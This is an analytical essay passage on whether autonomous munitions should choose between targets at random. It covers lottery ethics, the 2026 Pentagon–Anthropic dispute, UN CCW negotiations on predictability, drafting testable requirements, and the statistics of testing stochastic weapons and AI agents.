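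Defenders of lotteries make the stronger claim that chance can be the fair way to select. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that when several people have equal claims to something that only some can have, a lottery partly satisfies each claim by giving everyone an equal chance. In one of his examples, someone must go on a military mission that will probably be fatal, and each candidate has a claim not to be sent.

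It is unclear whether the crews of A and B have any such claim against their attacker, since the law of war generally permits killing both. If they have none, fairness to them is no reason to hold a lottery. If they have some claim, an even draw is fairer to them than a rule that always kills the crew of A because of a difference of 0.01, and fairer than a softmax draw that selects A 62% of the time. Neither view supports a draw when B is beside the clinic, because the patients have a stronger claim than either crew, and attacking A respects it with little loss of military advantage.

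Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lotteries are valuable because they keep reasons, including bad ones, out of a decision. A gunner might aim at B because its crew belongs to a unit that killed a friend. Selecting the target at random would prevent that grudge from affecting the choice.

The opposing view is that a random draw should never decide whether someone dies. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller quotes several writers whose arguments lean towards this view. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that every use of force requires a human being to "decide afresh". Daniele Amoroso and colleagues held that killing is arbitrary unless it is based on human judgement, because only people fully appreciate the value of a life. Letting a random draw decide whether to kill seems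 to be the clearest example of what these writers oppose.

Heller rejects these arguments on the ground that autonomous weapons do not decide anything. On this view, they carry out targeting rules that people have given them, so when one kills, the people who determined what kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill. This account only partly fits the draw, because although a person wrote the rule that allowed both A and B as targets, nobody decided that B's crew should die rather than A's.

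A fixed rule would not supply that decision either. If the munition always attacks the target with the highest score, nobody decides afresh to kill A's crew. Heyns's objection therefore applies to autonomous weapons in general, and removing the random draw would not answer it. The remaining objection to the draw itself is that B's crew die for no reason that distinguishes them from A's. But A's lead of 0.01 is hardly a reason to kill its crew instead, because the error in the scores is just as large.

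People are often no better. A tank gunner who faces two similar vehicles may fire at the left-hand one out of habit. Heller cites decades of psychological research on how bias, stress and anger distort decisions in combat, and argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who does not exist. This research shows that people often choose badly, but not that a person and a random draw are interchangeable, even when both select without a reason. The gunner might notice the clinic while taking aim and no longer select arbitrarily, which software can do only if someone has built it to look for clinics.

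### The 2026 dispute over frontier models

In 2026, the US Defense Department (which also calls itself the Department of War) and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly over whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and particularly Anthropic's language model Claude, were ready to select targets. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

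In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote on February 26 that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the department had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. In a CBS interview quoted in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), he said that AI models had "a basic unpredictability" that nobody had solved technically.

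The department's replies were mostly about who should decide. According to the court's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

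Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued for more autonomy. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. One example was an automatic counterattack in space, which would endanger few people, against a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. Another was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's two issues were "red herrings" and pointed to the department's existing policies and safety tests.

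Parnell and Michael may not have contradicted each other, because under the directive a commander's decision to switch on an automatic laser could count as human involvement. Michael's examples show why the military wants weapons that act faster than people, but they are not evidence that a frontier model could run one reliably. Michael said autonomy would be real "someday". Anthropic based its judgement on its training and testing of Claude, and it had a commercial reason to give way, since refusing put its government business at risk.

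After Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. On August 27, the district court held one designation unlawful, noting that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A federal appeals court upheld the other on September 25 by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

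Both sides were therefore worried about unpredictability. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong target, while the department feared that one would stop mid-mission. Neither fear is about a deliberate random choice between A and B, and turning off random sampling would not remove either. In April, the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the department was using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about future weapons.

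### Four ways to design the choice

The simplest design is a fixed rule, which need not always select the target with the highest score. The software could treat A and B as tied, select the one with the lower expected harm to civilians, and use a set order, such as nearest first, if they are still tied. Testers and commanders can work with such a rule, and munitions that share the same information can divide targets without duplicating attacks. However, an enemy can tailor decoys to the rule, and a fault can affect the whole force at once.

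A designer who wants to use random choice can record the seed so that investigators can later reproduce the choice. Each munition needs its own seed, which the force must keep secret because an enemy who obtained it could predict the choices. Recording the seed does not tell the commander beforehand what the munition will do. For routes, planners can solve this by making the random choice before launch and telling their own side the result. The commander then knows the route, but the enemy still cannot predict it. This method does not work for targets that the munition discovers in flight.

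If random choice is restricted to manoeuvre, the munition varies its approach and timing while a fixed rule selects the target. This keeps the whole benefit of randomising in the two-route game, provided the routes are similarly safe for people on the ground. Decoys remain a problem, though better sensors may deal with them more effectively than a random draw that wastes some munitions.

The last design refers near-ties to a person. When the scores of A and B fall within a set margin, the munition sends both images to an operator and waits. The operator may have no better grounds than the scores for preferring A, but may recognise the clinic. Scharre regards a human who must authorise each attack as a natural fail-safe, and the weapon would become semi-autonomous for referred attacks. Referral requires a working link and more time than Michael's 90-second missile would allow. If ten munitions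 refer near-ties to one operator within the same minute, that person has six seconds for each and will probably start picking too. The designer must also specify what the munition does if no answer comes. If the default is a random draw, an enemy can trigger it by jamming the link, so holding fire or following the fixed rule would be safer.

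## Writing a predictability requirement that can be tested

Whichever design the officials choose, drafters must specify the weapon's required behavior precisely enough for a tester to check it. "The weapon shall be predictable" is too vague. A tester who watches the munition attack A and then B could report a failure, because nobody could forecast either attack, or a success, because both targets were military vehicles. Drafters who look to international and national policy for a better standard will find that diplomats spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to use the word "predictable" at all.

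### What the UN negotiators wrote and removed

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

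The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The December 18 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control those effects, for example by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. States should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand its capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. The draft does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable".

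*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January objected that agreed language on both was missing. By July, the chair had put it back. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the new draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The ICRC, which has called since 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, urged states to keep this clause and the ban based on effects. It also wanted to keep a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". That requirement would have applied directly to a random draw between A and B, although the drafter would still need a number to define "adequately".

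On September 3, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair told delegates that some of them did not think these words were agreed terms in the law of war or had a shared meaning. The chair kept the words and added an explanation, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair also softened the demand for understanding, arguing that nobody can ensure that people understand a weapon, only that they are able to.

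The words were removed the next day. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through heavy cuts in a closed session. The cuts included the requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the diplomats also removed a requirement for humans to review AI-selected targets.

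The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen, but public statements support the general picture. A week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate regretted "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute. At the same meeting, the chair said the adopted standard requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

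Turkey stated for the record that it reads "must" in the text as reflecting only obligations that each state already has. If other governments read it that way, even the surviving language on effects adds nothing to existing law.

The chair also clarified that a "specific group of targets", in the group's description of an autonomous weapon, means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, according to a United Nations transcript of September 4. A class of targets within which the system determines what to engage does not count. A munition that may attack any armoured vehicle in an area therefore falls within the description. If a commander picks out the column containing A and B and lets the munition choose randomly between them, it may fall outside, even though the random choice is identical. A ministry that required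 predictability only of weapons that fit the description could therefore miss the second case.

### The November conference, the General Assembly and the US directive

The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 did not restore the lost words. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the states eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who criticizes the outcome, says the instrument has no clear content or legal status. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) describes a firmer-sounding commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Neither account contains a standard of predictability that a drafter could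 use.

The UN General Assembly has mostly pushed for the talks to move faster. In its 2025 resolution, it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations". The following October, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote shows wide support for action, but not which meaning of "predictable" those states would accept.

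American policy is also unsettled. The June memorandum allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09. That period ended on September 3, and by late September the government had published no new version. 凤凰网 adds that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those that diplomats removed from the UN text, including reliance on human judgement in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An American drafter therefore cannot assume that these provisions will survive the update.

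### Predictable process, actions or effects

The dispute over words comes from a disagreement about whether people need to be able to predict how the weapon works, what it will do each time, or only what harm and damage will result.

The case for a standard based only on effects starts with older weapons. An artillery crew cannot say where a particular shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter, and the commander judges whether a hit anywhere in that area would be acceptable. A draw between A and B on the salt flat is no worse, and arguably better, because the munition might strike in only two places. A standard based on effects also lets engineers randomise the approach route so that an enemy cannot predict it, and it avoids terms such as "explainability", for which governments have no shared definition. Russia's delegate went further, telling the September meeting that existing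 law fully covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

However, a weapon's effects are hard to forecast in places where nobody has tested it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues that adequately understanding a system's effects depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The artillery crew can trust their figures in a new valley because the same physics applies there. Testers have no such assurance that a neural network will behave in new conditions as it did in tests. Mud on the civilian truck or an unusual viewing angle might raise C's score above A's, and a tester who never tried those conditions would not know.

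There are other technical objections to relying on tests alone. An enemy will look for scenes that testers left out. A software update or learning in the field can also make the weapon different from the one they tested. The December draft partly addressed such changes by asking states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

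Simulation can supply millions of extra runs, but they cover only what its builders thought to include. If nobody modelled how wet canvas reflects radar, no number of simulated runs would reveal that the munition mistakes a wet truck for armour. Stop Killer Robots otherwise welcomed the same clause of the draft, but urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations".

Knowing the process does not guarantee good effects either. An engineer can explain every line of code in the softmax draw, but the weapon will still sometimes attack the civilian truck. Requiring explainability could also exclude a well-tested network while allowing a landmine, because anyone can understand how a landmine is triggered.

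Those who want each action to be predictable can point to the commander's duties, which apply to each individual attack. If B is beside the clinic, knowing that the munition usually attacks vehicles on open ground is little help. The human review that diplomats removed from the UN text would have dealt with this, because a person who sees that the munition is about to attack B can also check what is next to it. But the requirement would also affect weapons that don't choose at random. The radar-hunting munition follows a fixed rule, and its user still does not know which radar it will find. Applied strictly, a requirement to know each target beforehand would exclude most autonomous weapons, so the argument for it is about autonomy in general rather than random choice.

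The most useful requirement would probably specify the weapon's effects and also require access to its decision process as evidence. The effects matter legally and to the commander. The code and scores help a tester judge whether good results in one valley will hold in another.

### Three requirements a tester can check

Take the munition with a softmax draw at a temperature of 0.1, facing A, B and C. It selects A 49.6% of the time, B 44.9% and the civilian truck 5.5%. (These figures and all those below are illustrations, not data about a real weapon.)

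A repeatability requirement might read: "Given the same inputs and starting state, the weapon shall select the same target." The munition fails this requirement because the chance that two runs select the same target is 0.496² + 0.449² + 0.055², or about 45%. In five runs, a tester has about a 95% chance of seeing at least two different targets.

The drafter of a repeatability requirement has to specify whether the random seed counts as an input. If it does, a munition that chooses randomly can pass, although the commander in the field is no better informed about what it will do. The test also has to be run on a bench with recorded sensor data, because no two flights produce identical inputs. Repeatability helps engineers reproduce faults, but a munition that attacked a civilian truck every time would pass, so passing does not show that a munition chooses well.

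Another option is to set tolerances for the shares: "In this scene, the weapon shall select A in 45% to 55% of runs, B in 40% to 50%, and C in no more than 6%." The munition can meet this requirement, and testing against it would also reveal some mistakes in later versions. If an update accidentally doubled the temperature to 0.2, the shares would become 43.8%, 41.6% and 14.6%, putting A and C outside their limits.

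The last clause is weak because "no more than 6%" allows the munition to attack a civilian truck in about one run in 17. Whoever wrote it may not have noticed, because the figure came from measuring what the software already did. Tolerances on how often each option is chosen suit decisions where the designer wants particular odds and every option is acceptable. In the earlier game with two approach routes, for example, testing against such a tolerance would show whether the odds had drifted from the best mix.

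For targets, the most important requirement is that every possible choice is acceptable. The munition fails this requirement because it can select C. Lowering the temperature would make that rarer but not impossible. To pass, the software needs a rule that removes C before the random draw. Engineers can use the term "admissible set" for the options that rules and limits leave open before any random draw. With C removed, the munition selects A 52.5% of the time and B 47.5%.

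Whether it then passes depends on what "acceptable" means, so the drafter needs written criteria. A and B both qualify on the salt flat, but B should not qualify in the town, and criteria that mention only the type of vehicle would not account for the clinic. The ICRC has proposed shortening the list of targets by restricting autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. This would exclude objects that are targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example of such an object is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and is back in civilian service by the time of the strike.

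A tester can check the acceptability requirement mainly by reading the selection code and running it on many lists of objects and scores. Test flights are a poor check because no number of them can prove that a rare choice is impossible. But the code check covers only selection. If the camera identifies C, a civilian truck, as an armoured vehicle, C enters the admissible set, and the munition attacks it even though the selection software works as required. The drafter therefore needs a separate limit on misclassification, which must be statistical because no classifier is perfect.

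| Requirement | Always the highest score | Softmax at 0.1 | Softmax at 0.1, with C removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, same action | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Shares within the tolerances above | Not met, with A at 100% and B at 0% | Can be met | Can be met |
| Every possible choice acceptable | Met in this scene | Not met | Met if A and B are both acceptable |

The fixed rule succeeds in the bottom row because A and B score higher than the civilian truck. If earlier strikes have destroyed both, the truck is the highest-scoring object left, and the munition will attack it unless the software sets a minimum score or includes an option to attack nothing.

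### Common drafting faults

A good average score can include rare bad choices. Suppose a contract requires the selected targets to have an average score of at least 0.80. The munition's average is 0.496 × 0.82 + 0.449 × 0.81 + 0.055 × 0.60, or about 0.803, so it passes even though it attacks a civilian in one run in 18. Pooling results from different scenes makes these attacks even harder to detect. If only one test scene in a hundred includes a truck, the munition attacks a civilian in about one run in 1,800 overall, and would meet a limit of one in 1,000. The drafter should limit how often the worst kind of outcome occurs, separately for each kind of scene.

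Another fault is to leave out the operating conditions. With one civilian truck in view, the munition meets a 6% limit on attacks against civilians. With two, the chance of attacking one of them is 10.4%. If an earlier munition has destroyed A, leaving B and one truck, the chance of attacking the truck is 10.9%. The software is the same in all three cases. The UN draft's limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements are a reasonable start on a list of conditions, but a drafter also needs to cover what else may be in view, the weather, the state of the sensors and what previous attacks have changed.

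Drafters also forget the confidence level. Without one, a requirement such as "No more than 1% of attacks shall be on civilian objects" does not specify how much evidence is enough. If the tester runs the scene 20 times, the munition has about a one in three chance of never selecting C, and would appear to meet the limit even though its true rate is more than five times the limit. Requiring 95% confidence means that a weapon over the limit must have no more than a 5% chance of passing. The tester can then calculate the number of runs from the limit and the confidence level.

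A version that avoids these faults might read as follows, again with invented figures:

> This requirement applies by day, in dry or wet weather, with up to 20 civilian vehicles in view, and whether or not earlier attacks have destroyed some of the targets. The selection software shall exclude every object classified as civilian and every object within 100 metres of a listed protected site. If nothing remains, the weapon shall not attack. The weapon shall classify a civilian vehicle as military in no more than one case in 1,000. Tests shall show this with 95% confidence, separately for each type of vehicle and each kind of weather.

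A tester can check the exclusions in the code and measure the misclassification rate in trials. The munition may still choose between A and B at random if both remain after the exclusions, but it cannot choose B if the clinic is on the list. The requirement does not protect a clinic that nobody has listed, and testing against the requirement would not expose that gap.

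## Working out how many repeated runs are needed

Once a requirement sets a limit and a confidence level, the tester can calculate how many runs to make. One run per scene would be enough if the munition always did the same thing in that scene. When it chooses by random draw, a run that ends in an attack on A shows only that it can choose A.

Charles Ovink, of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, told a House of Lords inquiry in March 2023 that it was unclear whether any proven, effective methods existed for testing non-deterministic systems, and warned that "runs of the same test may not generate the same results" (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). By "non-deterministic" Ovink meant less predictable and more adaptable, which covers much more than a random draw. Statisticians have had good methods for a simple random draw for decades,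 but these methods assume that the runs are independent and that the system stays the same, and an adaptable system may violate both assumptions.

### What a clean record shows

The tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) advises military testers to give a language model the same input many times, and adds that variation may be harmless if the model does not switch between acceptable and unacceptable answers. By that standard, even one attack on the civilian truck is a failure, while switching between A and B on the salt flat is not.

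Suppose the munition fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean record is unlikely, so the tester can rule out any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten runs, this is 25.9%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let AI agents act without human approval, gives the same figure and warns that people easily misread it. The figure is the highest failure rate that ten clean runs cannot rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

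| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence. A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned policies on a simulated robot, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, compared with 59 for 95% confidence.

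Flying a munition three million times is impractical, and simulated runs cover only what their builders modelled. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and argues that when harms are rare enough, evaluators should stop asking for bigger tests and require other kinds of evidence. For the munition, that evidence could be the code that excludes civilian objects before the draw.

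A low failure rate per attack can still mean frequent failures across a force. If each attack has a 1% chance of hitting a civilian object, 100 independent attacks have a 63% chance of at least one such hit. (The munitions figures here and below are invented for illustration.) The drafter therefore has to derive the failure-rate limit for one attack from the number of attacks the force expects to make.

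Requiring a perfect record can also reject a good weapon. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The tester can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures in a longer test. Three or fewer failures in 773 runs still show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and the munition above would pass this test more than 99% of the time.

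The problem grows when a requirement applies separately to many conditions. The sample requirement for the munition allowed it to misclassify no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 in each combination of vehicle type and weather. Five vehicle types and four kinds of weather make 20 combinations, so the tester needs 59,900 independent cases without an error. A classifier that makes only one error in 10,000 has about a one in 400 chance of classifying all of them correctly. Without this calculation, a drafter might write a requirement that almost no acceptable weapon could pass.

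### Rare choices and common ones

At a temperature of 0.1, the munition selects the civilian truck C in 5.5% of runs. There is a 57% chance (0.945¹⁰) that it won't select C in any of ten runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing C selected at least once, the tester needs 53 runs. At a temperature of 0.02, the munition selects C about once in 96,000 runs, so the tester would need about 288,000.

Estimating how often the munition selects A is a different task. For a share *p*, the number of runs that gives a margin of error *d* with 95% confidence is approximately:

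*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, so a tester who wants to estimate any share to within 5 percentage points needs at most about 385 runs. A's share is 49.6%, so estimating it takes nearly all of them. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 9,600 runs, because a margin one-fifth as wide requires 25 times as many runs.

For C, the same formula gives only 80 runs for a 5-point margin, but that margin is too wide to be useful. If the munition attacked the civilian truck in 5.5% of runs, give or take 5 points, a tester would not know whether this happens once in 200 runs or once in ten. A 1-point margin requires about 2,000 runs.

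A tester who can read the software's probabilities just before the draw can avoid most of this effort, because a single run shows that C has a 5.5% chance. Kaur makes the related point that, for AI models, a more sensitive measure can make it possible to test for a rare harm when a larger sample cannot. However, one reading shows the probabilities for only one set of scores, so the tester still needs more runs to learn how camera noise and changing light alter those scores.

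### Repeats and new situations

A tester who runs a munition through one situation 299 times without a failure has shown that its failure rate in that situation is below 1%. The munition might still fail every time on a wet road. To learn about variation both within and between situations, the tester might choose 30 situations and run each ten times. Those 300 runs give less information than 300 independent runs would, because runs in the same situation tend to have similar results.

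Researchers who study people and animals have long dealt with this problem. As *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains, animals on one farm are more alike than animals picked from the whole population, so a sample from a few farms contains less information than its size suggests. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the usual correction, which divides the number of observations by the design effect:

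design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs in each situation, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same situation, which equals the share of total variation that comes from differences between situations. If ρ is 1, the munition always gives the same result in a given situation, and the last nine repeats add no information. If ρ is 0, the failure rate is the same everywhere, and a repeat is as informative as a run in a new situation.

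With ten runs per situation and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs. If none of the 300 fails, the tester can conclude only that the average failure rate across such situations is below about 5.3%.

| Correlation within a situation | What 300 runs are worth | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
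| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

These bounds are rules of thumb, because statisticians devised the design effect for estimating averages, not for judging clean records. A clean record also cannot be used to estimate the correlation, ρ, because every run gave the same result. The tester has to take ρ from earlier tests or assume a value. The cautious choice is 1, which means counting situations and ignoring repeats.

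Measurements on language models suggest that 0.5 is a plausible value. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same questions up to 64 times each. On a set of tasks requiring reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. For the 300 clean runs, those values would give bounds of 3.7% and 7.6%. Answering questions is very different from selecting targets, so a weapon's tester would need to measure the correlation on the weapon itself.

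*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 60,000 attempts by AI agents to fix software faults and ten runs for each of 500 tasks in every set-up. The overall score in a set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. One agent solved a task on 34.4% of attempts on average. If that chance had been the same for every task, the agent would have solved only 0.5% of tasks five times out of five, and 88% at least once in five attempts. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, so its average was a poor guide to how it would do on most individual tasks.

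### Dividing the budget

If a new situation costs no more than a repeat, the tester should run as many situations as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues explain why. For *n* situations with *T* runs each, the variance of the estimated average is:

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*)

where σ_b² is the variance between situations and σ_w² the variance within them. With the total *nT* fixed, the second term stays the same however the tester divides the runs, while the first shrinks as *n* grows. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of ten then reduces the standard error by 68%.

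In a simulator, a new situation may cost almost nothing. On a test range, crews have to move vehicles, clear the area and perhaps wait for rain. If preparing a situation costs *k* times as much as one flight, the best number of flights in each is approximately:

*m* = √(*k*(1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose preparing each situation costs as much as nine flights, and the correlation between flights in the same situation is 0.5. The best number of flights per situation is then three. The money that pays for 30 situations with ten flights each would also pay for 47 situations with three flights each. The 141 flights in the second plan give as much information as about 71 independent runs, compared with about 55 for the 300 flights in the first. Flying each situation only once would pay for 57 situations, and so only 57 independent runs, because more of the money would go on preparation.

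These formulas are for estimating an average, which is not always what the tester wants. Suppose only ten of 300 situations include a civilian truck, and the munition flies each situation once. The munition has a 57% chance of never selecting a truck, just as in ten repeats of one scene. If the requirement limits attacks on civilians separately in each kind of scene, the scenes with trucks need enough runs of their own. No formula for the number of runs can determine which situations to include.

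The tester also needs at least two runs in some situations to tell random choices apart from differences between scenes, and many more to measure the correlation well. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, but took 32 or more on complex reasoning. It is therefore sensible to repeat a few situations many times, estimate the correlation from the results, and use most of the remaining runs on new situations.

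Studies of coding agents differ widely in how they divide runs between tasks and repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 500 tasks ten times each, while *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of a single task for each pairing tested. Fifty-two runs have about a 95% chance of revealing behaviour that occurs in 5.5% of runs of that task, but they cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only in other tasks.

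### When testers can stop early

If the requirement allows no failures, testers can stop as soon as one occurs. The munition with a temperature of 0.1 first selects C after 18 runs on average, so rejecting it will rarely take close to 299 runs. Testers still have to complete all 299 if a munition never fails.

If the requirement allows some failures, testers can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They choose an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. After each run, they divide the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable rate by their probability under the acceptable rate. They reject the weapon if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accept it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and keep testing otherwise.

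*AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that should succeed in 90% of runs, where 80% would be unacceptable. A fixed-length test takes about 109 runs. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the sequential test takes about 52 runs on average, roughly half as many. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the paper gives an average of 34 runs, but Wald's formula with the same error limits gives about 54, which is still roughly half the fixed-length number.

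*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a larger saving, from 184 runs to about 58, when the two success rates are 85% and 95%. However, the 184 comes from a general formula for estimating any rate to within 10 points. A test with a fixed number of runs, designed to distinguish those two rates, would take about 90, so the real saving is closer to a third.

The saving is smallest when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, because the ratio then moves slowly towards either limit. Testers should set a maximum number of runs before booking a test range, since a sequential test can take many more runs than average.

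Testers must choose the stopping rule before they see the results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that the guarantee no longer holds if a team watches the results and stops when they look good. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 299 clean runs. If the developer may restart the count after each failed test, the munition has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests. An approving official who sees only the clean record will not know about the earlier attempts.

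*AnyRank* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, describes more flexible statistical tests that remain valid whenever the tester stops, because they correct for repeated looks at the data. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while a policy still has a realistic chance of passing. A tester who does this and recalculates the ordinary bound after each batch also needs to correct for repeated looks.

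### The assumptions behind established test methods

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues published the most detailed recent study of these assumptions for military AI. It covers agentic AI in command and control, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory. The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO military organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examined, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts in July and August.

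The study examined what each method assumes about the system under test. The researchers identified eight assumptions and concluded that agentic AI weakens all of them.

| What established methods assume | What weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the relevant behaviour and divide it into classes | Agents devise new actions as they work |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
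| The connected platforms and tools stay the same | Agents can gain tools and subagents after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Variation builds up over many steps, and memory persists |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories change behaviour with no declared change |
| The objective stays the same | Agents reorder their priorities |
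| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents act on each other's unpredictable output |
| A human operator can supervise the system | Opacity, speed and delegation make it hard to intervene |

Richard and colleagues explain the consequence using an assurance case, a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the fielded system behaves differently from the one tested, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even if the test results are accurate and the claim is clear. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that a system is suitable for a particular role or that its variation stays within stated bounds.

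Sample-size formulas depend on the fourth assumption, repeatability, which can hold even when runs give different results. For example, a munition satisfies it if it chooses between A and B with equal probability, using a new seed each time and no memory of earlier runs. Random choice alone therefore does not prevent statistical testing.

Richard and colleagues recommend checking the stability of a more complicated system against a baseline of run-to-run variation, which they call a variance floor. The tester runs the same task repeatedly with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory, and records each run's sequence of reasoning steps and tool use, and the final result. Later behaviour that falls outside the baseline may indicate that the system has changed. Without a baseline, a tester who sees a planning agent take 40 minutes instead of 30 cannot tell a fault from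 ordinary variation.

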